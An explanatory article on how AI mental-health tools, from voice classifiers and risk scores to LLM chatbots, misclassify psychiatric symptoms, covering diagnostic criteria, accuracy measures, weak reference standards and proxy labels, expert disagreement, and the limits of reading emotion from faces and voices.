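# How AI mental-health tools misclassify symptoms

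## AI tools that read emotion and behaviour, and how a mental disorder is diagnosed

AI mental-health tools estimate a person's emotional state, symptoms or likely psychiatric diagnosis from data such as speech, video, written messages, phone activity or medical records. Health services use some to decide whom to contact or assess first, clinicians use others to help with diagnosis, and members of the public consult general chatbots on their own. A tool misclassifies a person when its output differs from the reference standard, the judgement researchers score it against. Ideally that judgement comes from a structured clinical interview, in which a trained interviewer asks fixed questions and follows fixed rules.

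### The main kinds of tool

Many of the tools are classifiers, programs that sort people into categories. Developers fit them to examples with known answers, such as a few hundred voice recordings, each labelled with whether the speaker had depression. In *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, Cruz-Gonzalez, He and colleagues (2025) reviewed 85 studies, 33 of them on diagnosis. Depression was the most common target, and the inputs included brain scans, blood samples, health records and questionnaire answers.

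Voice is a popular input because people with depression may speak more slowly, in a flatter tone and with more negative words (Zheng and Zhang, 2025, *Psychiatry in the age of AI*). The Californian company Kintsugi built a product on this idea. In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its founder Grace Chang described software that scores 20 seconds of ordinary speech during a telehealth call and prompts the clinician to ask more.

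Other classifiers use camera data. EarliPoint, an aid to diagnosing autism in toddlers, tracks where a child looks during about 12 minutes of short video scenes, because reduced attention to eyes and faces is an early marker of autism. For text, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a taxonomy for identifying users whose messages may show signs of serious mental illness. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

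Phone data are the least tested of these inputs. Researchers combine movement, location, sleep and screen-use logs, and some have reported accuracy above 90% for detecting anxiety. But *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) reports that the typical study has about 60 participants and that only 2% of studies checked the model on data from outside the original project. High accuracy in a group that small, whose data were also used to build the model, is weak evidence that the model will work for other people.

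Other tools calculate a risk score from health records. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run one, called REACH VET, since 2017. According to the news report *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the software scans patients' records each month, identifies those in the top 0.1% for predicted suicide risk and alerts coordinators at VA medical centres, who then offer support. The developers of version 2.0 used data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, according to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. REACH VET ranks patients rather than diagnosing them, so some will always be in the top 0.1%, however high or low their actual risk.

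Intake chatbots gather information before a first appointment. Wysa Digital Referral Assistant does this for several branches of NHS Talking Therapies, the English public service for anxiety and depression. It collects personal details and then the answers to standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depressive symptoms over the past two weeks and is scored from 0 to 27. It writes a report for the clinician and flags people who meet the service's criteria for review. A rival product, Limbic Access, operates in about 40% of the services. Such tools must not label the patient's problem, because the service's manual says nobody should do so before a full assessment led by a clinician. NICE, which evaluates treatments and devices for the NHS, quotes this rule in *Information about the technologies*.

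The last type of tool is the large language model (LLM), the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, and anyone can ask one for a diagnosis. Some developers build versions specifically for diagnosis. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, linked LLMs to a database of disorders and symptoms from the main American diagnostic manual, with a search that matches descriptions by meaning instead of exact wording. Most use is less formal. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, surveyed 766 professionals who provide psychotherapy and found that 54.6% had deliberately used generative AI in that work, mostly ChatGPT. Treatment planning was the most common purpose. The survey's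 list of purposes did not include diagnosis, so it does not measure how many therapists use ChatGPT to diagnose clients. The respondents were also volunteers, and more than half were German.

### What clinics use in 2026

REACH VET and the two NHS chatbots are in routine use. NICE endorsed the chatbots in July 2025 on the condition that the NHS keeps collecting evidence about them. Formal diagnostic aids are much rarer than the volume of research suggests. Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health*, searched the FDA's databases up to 14 May 2026 for prescription or clinician-directed mental-health software and found 16 authorised products. Twelve support treatment and four support diagnosis. The four diagnostic products cover only attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism, not depression, anxiety disorders, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia.

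Even those four have limited official roles. The two ADHD products, TOVA and QbTest, measure attention and impulsivity during a dull computer task. According to Gupta (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, devices of this type do not provide a diagnosis, while the two autism aids, EarliPoint and Canvas Dx, give clinicians a statistical estimate of whether a child may have the condition. Authorisation also does not always require direct evidence that a device helps patients. Under the FDA's most common route, a manufacturer can instead show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TOVA's current version was authorised this way, by comparison with QbTest. Albitar and colleagues confirmed only that each product had a live website, not how many clinics use it.

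Kintsugi tried to get a voice test for depression onto that list. By Chang's account, the company worked with the FDA for four years and compared its model with a structured clinical interview in a pivotal study. Kintsugi had closed by February 2026. Chang announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that it was releasing its research and models to the public.

AI tools are far less controlled outside the clinic. Most mental-health apps on sale are wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed. People also turn to general chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors, cites a study in which 13.1% of US young people had used generative AI for mental-health advice.

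### How clinicians diagnose

Most mental disorders have no equivalent of the blood test for diabetes, so psychiatrists define them by what patients report and what clinicians observe. The definitions are in two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD. The current version of the DSM, the DSM-5-TR, was published in 2022, and the eleventh edition of the ICD (ICD-11) took effect the same year.

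Major depression shows how the definitions work. Under the DSM-5-TR a clinician has to establish four things:

1. The person has at least five of nine symptoms, and at least one of them is depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven are a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, visible agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.
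2. The symptoms have occurred together over the same two weeks, most of them nearly every day, and they are a change from how the person was before.
3. They cause significant distress, or they impair the person's work, social life or other functioning.
4. Nothing else explains them better. The clinician rules out the effects of drugs and medicines, medical conditions such as an underactive thyroid, and psychotic disorders. A past episode of mania or hypomania (abnormally high mood and energy) also rules out the diagnosis, because it points to bipolar disorder.

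The ICD-11 criteria are similar. They add hopelessness, for a total of ten symptoms, and still require at least five symptoms for two weeks. They are stricter for people who have recently lost someone.

These definitions are difficult for software partly because people with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms. Depression has no single pattern for a classifier to find. Two patients who each have five of the nine symptoms may share only one, so one may sleep too much and feel worthless while the other barely sleeps and can't concentrate.

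The other is the fourth condition. Neither 20 seconds of speech nor a PHQ-9 score can establish whether someone had a manic episode six years ago. The nine questions on the PHQ-9 closely follow the nine DSM symptoms, but none covers mania, medicines or thyroid disease. A tool can therefore identify every symptom correctly and still lack the information needed to make the diagnosis.

### From sign to decision

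To diagnose a mental disorder, a clinician first observes signs, such as slow speech or a still face, without interpreting them. From these signs and what the patient reports, the clinician infers symptoms, such as low mood. The clinician then diagnoses a disorder by applying rules on duration, impairment and exclusions to the symptoms. The diagnosis informs decisions about treatment, referral or further tests.

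A case in the primary care guide helps to show where this fails. Ms A is a 27-year-old paralegal with generalised anxiety disorder who takes the antidepressant citalopram. Her PHQ-9 score has risen from 5 to 14, above the usual cut-off of 10 for possible depression. She is under stress at work, ruminates at night and feels exhausted by day, but she still enjoys her usual activities. The guide's case does not involve AI, but suppose a voice classifier scores her next phone call to the clinic, and she talks slowly and in a flat tone because she has hardly slept.

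If the software's output is "depressed mood" when her mood is fine, that is misinterpretation, which means reading a sign as the wrong symptom or as a symptom where there is none. It happens at the first link. Her fatigue, however, is real, and she reports it herself. If a tool registers the fatigue correctly but assigns it to major depression when it really comes from the worry that keeps her awake, which belongs to the anxiety disorder she already has, that is misattribution. This means assigning the right sign or symptom to the wrong cause or disorder, and it happens at the second link. Either error could lead to a higher dose of citalopram, which she has said she does not want because of the side effects.

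The opposite mistake is also possible. Ms A has a family history of major depression and her mother died by suicide, so blaming her exhaustion on a bad patch at work when she is becoming depressed would be the more dangerous error.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested the first link on its own. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews. Ten LLMs read the transcripts and 108 mostly early-career clinicians watched the videos, and each marked 100 items, mostly symptoms, as present, absent or not assessable. Three expert trainers set the reference answers. The best LLMs agreed with the experts on 72% of items, compared with 68% for the average clinician, so a transcript was enough for most of the list. It was not enough for nine items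 that depend on watching the patient, such as blunted emotional expression and restlessness. GPT-5.1, the LLM chosen for the main analysis, could not see these signs without the video, and it marked 17 of the 27 ratings for these items across the three interviews "not assessable". Three acted interviews are a small test, though, and real patients' symptoms are less clear-cut.

Lenz and colleagues also observe that most earlier LLM research skipped this step and went straight from text to diagnosis. If a tool outputs only "major depression" and is wrong, nobody can tell whether it misidentified the mood or the cause, and the two errors need different fixes.

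### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Researchers report errors with a few standard measures. In an invented example, a clinic tests 100 patients with a tool for major depression, and structured interviews show that 20 of them have it.

| | Has major depression | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Tool does not flag the patient | 5 | 64 | 69 |
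| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 15 of 31, or 48%. The other 16 are false alarms. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the condition, here 64 of 69, or 93%.

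The two predictive values are the probabilities that a positive or a negative result is correct, which is what a doctor needs to know when a result arrives and it isn't clear whether the patient is ill. In this clinic a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though sensitivity and specificity both seem reasonably high. The positive predictive value would be even lower if depression were rarer among the people tested.

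Overall accuracy is the share of all patients the tool classifies correctly, which is 15 plus 64 out of 100, or 79%. A program that never flagged anybody would have a higher accuracy, 80%, because it would be right about all 80 people without depression, but it would miss every depressed patient. When most people tested are well, accuracy mostly reflects how the tool classifies the well ones.

A single accuracy figure is rarely enough to judge a diagnostic aid, as the published results for the autism aids show. In a trial with 475 toddlers, EarliPoint had a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7%, so it missed 29 of every 100 children whom specialists diagnosed as autistic. Among the 335 children whose results carried high certainty, the figures rose to 78.0% and 85.4%. Canvas Dx, which combines two questionnaires with home videos, can also return "indeterminate". Albitar and colleagues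 report that in data from ordinary use its positive predictive value was 92.4%, but only 63.0% of children got a definite answer. The 92.4% does not cover the other 37%.

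## What counts as a wrong classification

An error rate is only as reliable as the reference standard used to calculate it. If the standard misclassifies a patient, researchers will record an error when the tool classifies that patient correctly and a success when it makes the same mistake.

### The usual reference standards

Four standards are common in research on mental-health AI. This is the usual order, from strongest to weakest:

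| Reference standard | How researchers get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structured clinical interview | A trained interviewer asks fixed questions and follows fixed rules | Slow and expensive, and two interviews can still give different answers |
| Clinician's diagnosis without a structured interview | A clinician assesses the patient in the usual way | Clinicians often disagree, especially about depression and anxiety |
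| Questionnaire cut-off | The person answers a form such as the PHQ-9, and a score of 10 or more counts as depression | Covers symptoms but not their causes |
| Self-reported diagnosis on social media | Researchers search for posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression" | Nobody checks whether it is true |

*Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a systematic review of datasets, also treats clinical diagnostic tools as the gold standard. It treats questionnaires as only a supplement, because people forget symptoms or give answers they think will look better.

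Even structured interviews can give different results for the same person. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches two people would reach by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the SCID, a widely used structured interview, *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 between raters and 0.56 to 0.78 when researchers repeated the interview later. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers used another structured interview, the DIA-X-5, twice on 60 people, about nine days apart. Kappa ranged from 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

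Clinicians who interview in their usual way agree less about depression. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes a test at 11 academic centres while the DSM-5 was being prepared. Two clinicians saw each patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. In adults, kappa was 0.67 for PTSD, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia, but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Kappa for major depression ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across centres. In children, kappa was 0.69 for autism and 0.61 for ADHD, the two conditions for which the FDA has authorised diagnostic software.

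Suppose two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. With a kappa of 0.28, only about 15 patients would get the diagnosis from both, and each clinician would diagnose about 15 people whom the other did not. A tool that copied one clinician exactly would look wrong about 30 of the 100 patients if researchers scored it against the other, and its sensitivity would be about 50%.

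The criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous DSM, so new wording can't explain the low figure. The field-trial researchers point to patients who have several disorders at once. One clinician might find that a patient meets the full criteria for PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would agree only on PTSD. Patients may also tell a second interviewer things they did not tell the first.

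Structured interviews tend to produce more diagnoses than ordinary practice. In *Navigating young minds*, a study of the Greek version of a structured interview for children and adolescents, the interview produced every diagnosis more often than clinicians had. Either the clinicians missed cases or the interview overdiagnoses, and comparing the two cannot show which.

### How accurate the PHQ-9 is

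Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Everyone had filled in the PHQ-9 and had a diagnostic interview within two weeks. In 47 of the studies, a clinician could follow up on answers and use judgement, as in the SCID. A score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% when compared with those interviews.

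Twenty other studies used scripted interviews that a layperson can read out without clinical judgement. Against these interviews, the PHQ-9 at the same cut-off had a sensitivity of only 64%, although its specificity was similar, at 88%. Negeri and colleagues suggest that many people diagnosed by scripted interview do not have major depression, so the PHQ-9 appears to have missed them. The choice of reference standard alone can therefore make a test look much worse.

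Accuracy also depends on who fills in the form. *Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder in adult patients* reports 95% sensitivity and 67% specificity against the SCID in Spanish primary care. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* reports 68.6% sensitivity and 79.6% specificity in Botswana against a brief interview called the MINI. The best cut-off also varies, from 5 to 12 across the studies in *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9*.

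For depression, these results make it debatable whether an ordinary clinician's diagnosis should carry more weight than the questionnaire. In the 47 studies with clinician-led interviews, about 14% of participants had major depression. At that rate, a sensitivity and specificity of 85% correspond to a kappa of about 0.5 between the PHQ-9 and the interview, well above the 0.28 between two clinicians in the field trials. The comparison favors the questionnaire, though, because Negeri and colleagues excluded psychiatric patients, while the field trials took place in clinics where many patients had several disorders. Most of the questionnaire studies also counted any major depressive episode as a case. People with bipolar disorder have such episodes, so their high scores could count as correct.

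### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a measure that researchers use in place of a diagnosis to train or test a model. Questionnaire scores are popular proxies because a person can complete the form in minutes without a clinician. The depression labels in DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of recorded interviews, come from the PHQ-8, which is about as accurate as the PHQ-9 but omits its question about thoughts of death or self-harm.

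A model can match such a label perfectly and still often be wrong about depression. Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 have major depression according to a clinician-led interview. This 10% rate is the average across all 100 of Negeri and colleagues' studies. With a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the PHQ-9 would sort them like this:

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
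| Has major depression | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Suppose a voice classifier predicts exactly who scores 10 or more. Its developers could truthfully report 100% accuracy against their labels. But it would be wrong about whether 150 people have major depression, and none of those errors would appear in the published results. Of the 220 people it flagged, only 85 (39%) would have major depression.

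Real models do not match their labels perfectly, and their errors add to those already in the labels. If a model had 90% sensitivity and specificity against the questionnaire, and its mistakes were unrelated to who was really depressed, its sensitivity and specificity for depression itself would both be 78%. About 28% of the people it flagged would have the disorder.

The proxy also makes a better model look worse. A classifier that identified exactly the 100 people with depression would find only 85 of the 220 high scorers, so its developers would report a sensitivity of 39% and probably abandon it.

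Ms A, the paralegal with an anxiety disorder and a PHQ-9 score of 14, could be one of the 135 false alarms. A model trained on PHQ-9 labels would be marked correct for calling her depressed, even if a full interview found that anxiety explained all her symptoms.

### Labels from social media

Posts and follows on social media are even easier to collect than questionnaires. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested three such proxies for schizophrenia, all from Twitter. They trained one classifier on people who followed a schizophrenia support organisation, one on people who had posted that they had the diagnosis, and one on people whose posts about a diagnosis looked genuine to psychiatrists. They trained a fourth on posts from patients diagnosed through clinical assessment, including the SCID. They then tested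 all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people.

The table shows each classifier's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it scores a random patient higher than a random healthy person. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training label | AUC on data of the same kind | AUC on the 29 test participants |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Reports a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
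| Reports a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that did best on data similar to its training data did worst on patients. It flagged 2 of the 20 patients and 5 of the 9 healthy people as having schizophrenia. It was trained on followers of a support organisation, who include relatives, clinicians and charities, so it had mostly learned how people talk about mental health as a topic. Its strongest cues were "mental health" and "help". It labelled one healthy person as having schizophrenia partly because of phrases such as "mental screenshot of notes", and it labelled a patient who swore a lot as healthy.

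The exact figures are unreliable because the test group was so small. The comparison also favoured the fourth classifier, because about 99% of the patient group's posts came from Facebook, while the three proxy classifiers were trained only on Twitter posts. Ernala and colleagues checked that the language on the two sites was similar, but the change of site could still explain part of the fall.

Researchers still use labels like these, but with more caution about what they mean. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026), a study of Reddit, treats a self-reported diagnosis as something a person did online, not as a verified diagnosis. For *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset covering seven disorders, an LLM selected posts that mentioned a diagnosis, prescription, treatment or similar evidence. Human reviewers found that 88 of 100 selected posts met this criterion. According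 to the paper, this check measures agreement with its own criterion, not diagnostic accuracy.

*Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) found that automatic labels produced many false positives from advocacy, metaphors and posts about other people. In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), a symptom classifier scored about 0.9 out of 1 on test data similar to its training data, but then assigned depressive symptoms to sports banter with high confidence. Both papers compared the labels with what people wrote, so they do not show how many of the writers have a disorder.

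### Definite errors and ambiguous cases in Korean cancer care

When a model and a clinician disagree, the clinician may be wrong, or the patient's words may not show which is right. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) examines how often each model was clearly wrong. Psychiatrists who specialise in cancer care interviewed 101 adults at three hospitals. During the interviews they scored 39 items, mostly psychiatric symptoms, from 0 to 3, with 2 or more meaning clinically significant. Another psychiatrist re-scored 30 of the interviews and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

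Three LLMs that have since been superseded, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the Korean transcripts using a shared set of rules. A mismatch meant that the model's score and the psychiatrist's score fell on opposite sides of the cut-off of 2. There were 904 mismatches, about 8% of all model ratings. A psychiatrist reviewed each one without knowing which model it came from. In 303 cases (34%), the transcript was too ambiguous to decide. The other 601 (66%) were definite model errors, with 359 scores too high and 242 too low.

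The team sorted the definite errors into eight types. Added up across the three models, the counts were:

| Type of error | What the model did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria application | Misjudged how frequent, lasting or disabling a symptom was | 259 |
| Implicit cues | Missed an indirect sign of emotion or made too much of it | 189 |
| Other information | Used evidence about a different symptom | 38 |
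| Somatic confounding | Confused physical and psychiatric symptoms | 30 |
| Construct misclassification | Matched a statement to the wrong clinical concept | 25 |
| Comprehension | Misunderstood what the patient literally said | 24 |
| Temporal misalignment | Got the timing of a symptom wrong | 23 |
| Personality attribution | Confused a lasting trait with a current symptom | 13 |

The implicit-cue errors are misinterpretations, and in 138 of the 189 the model's score was too low. The somatic confounding errors are misattributions, such as blaming depression for tiredness caused by cancer treatment, and all 30 made patients look more distressed than they were. In the criteria errors, the largest group, the model had usually found the right symptom but put it on the wrong side of the severity cut-off, which is neither misinterpretation nor misattribution.

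The split between ambiguous and definite cases appears reliable. A second psychiatrist independently reviewed 150 mismatches and agreed well with the first on which were ambiguous (kappa 0.82). The 303 ambiguous mismatches also came from only 170 patient ratings, so different models often disagreed with the psychiatrist over the same patient and symptom. This suggests that much of the ambiguity was in what patients said.

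The count of 601 is less certain. None of the eight types covers a mistake by the original psychiatrist, so the method assigns every definite error to the model. The review also covered only mismatches, so it could not find cases where the model and the psychiatrist made the same mistake. And the original psychiatrists could see the patient, while the models and the reviewers had only text.

### Experts who disagree about chatbot safety

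The Korean psychiatrists rated symptoms using shared rules. Experts agree much less when they judge whether a chatbot has answered a distressed person well. Developers use such judgements to train chatbots and test their safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

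Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The study's researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, but the average spread between ratings was marginally higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points) than for answers that might support suicidal thoughts (0.598). The spread for answers about ADHD was 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

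The low correlations do not all come from deep disagreement. Intraclass correlation compares the differences between raters with the real differences between the things they rate. If most of the answers were about equally good, the correlation would be low even for raters only half a point apart.

Two psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer set out the chatbot's limits. One gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the other gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to be a therapist and suggested professional help. Both understood the scale, but they had different views about what a chatbot should do.

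The researchers doubt that more discussion would resolve the experts' disagreement, because it might only push them to conform. The team also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*.

Other clinicians have agreed much more closely about similar material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk using VERA-MH, a rubric with set categories such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", and their agreement was about 0.77. This shows that expert disagreement about suicide risk is not inevitable. But the two studies differ in more than the rubric, so the comparison doesn't show that a better rubric would have raised agreement in the Stanford study. Clinicians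 can also apply a rubric consistently even if the rubric is wrong.

### Can an output be wrong when experts disagree?

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist and co-author of the Stanford study, says that none of the experts is necessarily wrong. If she is right, it might seem that nobody can call an AI output wrong either. The field trials appear to support this, because a tool that disagrees with one clinician about depression may well agree with another.

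Experts agree about some cases. The two psychiatrists who reviewed the mismatches in the Korean study agreed closely on which were ambiguous, and about two-thirds were unambiguous. Some errors also take little clinical judgement to spot. If a model counts a symptom from last year as a current one, a reader can find the mistake in the transcript. If it diagnoses major depressive disorder in someone with a known history of mania, the DSM criteria rule out that diagnosis.

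A classification can also be wrong when clinicians disagree about the right one. They might argue about whether Ms A's exhaustion comes from her anxiety disorder or from the start of a depression, but nothing in her case suggests mania, so a tool that reported mania would be wrong on either view. Later events can settle some disagreements, and they can also overturn a diagnosis that every clinician accepted. For example, a manic episode next year would show that a diagnosis of major depressive disorder had been wrong.

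When psychiatrists disagree about a case, scoring a tool against one of them measures only agreement with that psychiatrist. Averaging their ratings can be worse. If one rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, the average of 3 matches neither one's standard.

An output is a clear error if it contradicts the record or the diagnostic rules, or if competent clinicians with the same information agree that it is wrong. It is contested if those clinicians would split. In the Korean interviews, the main problem was missing information, and another question to the patient might have settled many of the cases. The best output in such cases is that the evidence is insufficient, like the "not assessable" option that Lenz and colleagues gave their LLMs. The dispute over chatbot boundaries is different because the two psychiatrists would still apply different standards if they knew more about the user.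 Developers have to choose one of those standards and disclose their choice.

Researchers can also report contested cases separately. Kim and colleagues recalculated their results without the 170 ambiguous patient ratings. All three models scored slightly better, and their ranking stayed the same.

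## Inferring a symptom from a face, a voice or a text

A tool that infers low mood from a still face or slow speech relies on three premises:

1. Low mood usually produces that sign.
2. Few other things produce it.
3. The tool measures the sign correctly.

If all three are true, the sign is good evidence of low mood. Any one of them can be false when the others are true, and a better camera or microphone helps only with measurement.

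Psychologists call this reasoning, from something visible back to a hidden state, a reverse inference. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for it in faces, mainly for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They argue that a facial movement reveals an emotion only if it meets four criteria. People must usually make the movement when they feel the emotion (reliability) and rarely make it otherwise (specificity). This pattern must hold across situations and cultures (generalisability), and the person must really be in that emotional state (validity). The first two criteria work like the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test.

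Validity is the hardest to check, because no instrument measures emotion directly. Researchers ask people how they feel, ask observers what they see, or assume that a situation causes a particular emotion, such as fear from an electric shock. As Barrett and colleagues point out, "accuracy" in these papers therefore usually means agreement between human judgements. Diagnostic software has the same problem with its reference standard, but it can at least be checked against a structured interview.

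### Do feelings produce typical faces?

People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but much less often than most of us assume. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 47 studies and 3,599 people, in which people made the expected face in an average of 19% of emotional episodes. The figure for individual emotions ranged from 15% to 25%. Even if it measured faces perfectly, software that reported an emotion only when it detected the expected face would therefore miss at least three episodes in four.

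Durán and Fernández-Dols later updated their meta-analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The average effect size for the co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted face was 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the expected face was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

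A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It estimates that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three-quarters of the results from earlier meta-analyses in that field and in personality research. The dispute is mostly about what to compare the numbers with. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for showing that faces and feelings are connected, but it means that differences in feeling account for only about 9% of the differences in expression, far too little to tell what a particular person feels.

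Some defenders of the link think research should not have focused on the six emotions. *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue as the Barrett review, proposed a much more detailed map of emotions and their expressions. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this approach in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with each person's report of what they felt. The average expression in response to a video predicted the average feeling very well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

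For individuals, the predictions were only modestly accurate. A single American's reaction accounted for 14.5% of the variation in the average expression, and a single Japanese participant's accounted for 3.1%. A mental-health tool has to score one patient, so it can't rely on averages as a film studio testing a trailer could. Participants also had instructions to use their faces expressively, because people in a pilot had said they were holding back, and this probably made the link look stronger than it is on an ordinary video call. The lead author works at Hume AI, which sells software that analyses audio.

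The evidence that an emotion shows on the face is some of the weakest for sadness, the emotion that matters most for depression. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found a close link between amusement and smiling but described the evidence on sadness as very limited. Even professional actors vary a lot in the faces they use to portray the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found moderately reliable and specific facial expressions for only fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13 emotions.

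Ordinary people's expressions are closer to the stereotype of an emotion when they pose it on request than when they feel it. A classifier trained on posed photographs may therefore learn what people think sadness looks like.

An emotion is also different from a symptom. Under the DSM, depressed mood has to be present nearly every day for two weeks. Even if a program detected sadness perfectly in a 12-minute video, its result would cover only those 12 minutes. Many people without depression are sad for that long, and many who have it still laugh at jokes.

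The evidence for inferring symptoms from the voice is somewhat better. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of English, Spanish and Dutch speakers in which slower speech consistently went with more severe depression. The paper's own classifier, tested on 52 Mandarin speakers, reached an F1 score of up to 89.6%. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 100% is a perfect score. Of the 52 speakers, 23 had major depression and 29 were healthy, so the study shows that depressed people sound different from healthy people, but not whether the classifier would distinguish depression from another illness that slows speech.

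### Other causes of the same sign

Specificity is the criterion researchers test least. Most studies of faces don't report how often people make the expected expression without feeling the emotion, so nobody can calculate how often the expression would mislead.

Research suggests that facial expressions can be a poor guide to emotion. Psychologists long treated one type of smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. But in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did. A triumphant face can also be misread. *Context Reconsidered* prints a close-up of a woman's face whose meaning changes once the reader learns that it is Serena Williams after beating her sister at the 2008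 US Open.

An invented patient shows what this means in a clinic. Mr B is 68 and has a routine video appointment. His face hardly moves, and his speech is slow and quiet. Software that scores the call detects all of this correctly and outputs "probable depression". At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Why it produces the signs | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Visible slowing is one of the nine DSM symptoms | Low mood or loss of interest over at least two weeks |
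| Parkinson's disease | It reduces movement, including the movements of the face and those used in speech | Tremor, stiffness, smaller handwriting, a neurological examination |
| A sedating medicine | Drowsiness dulls expression and slows speech | A new drug or a higher dose shortly before the change |
| None of these | He is tired or shy, or has always talked like this | Earlier recordings, or someone who knows him well |

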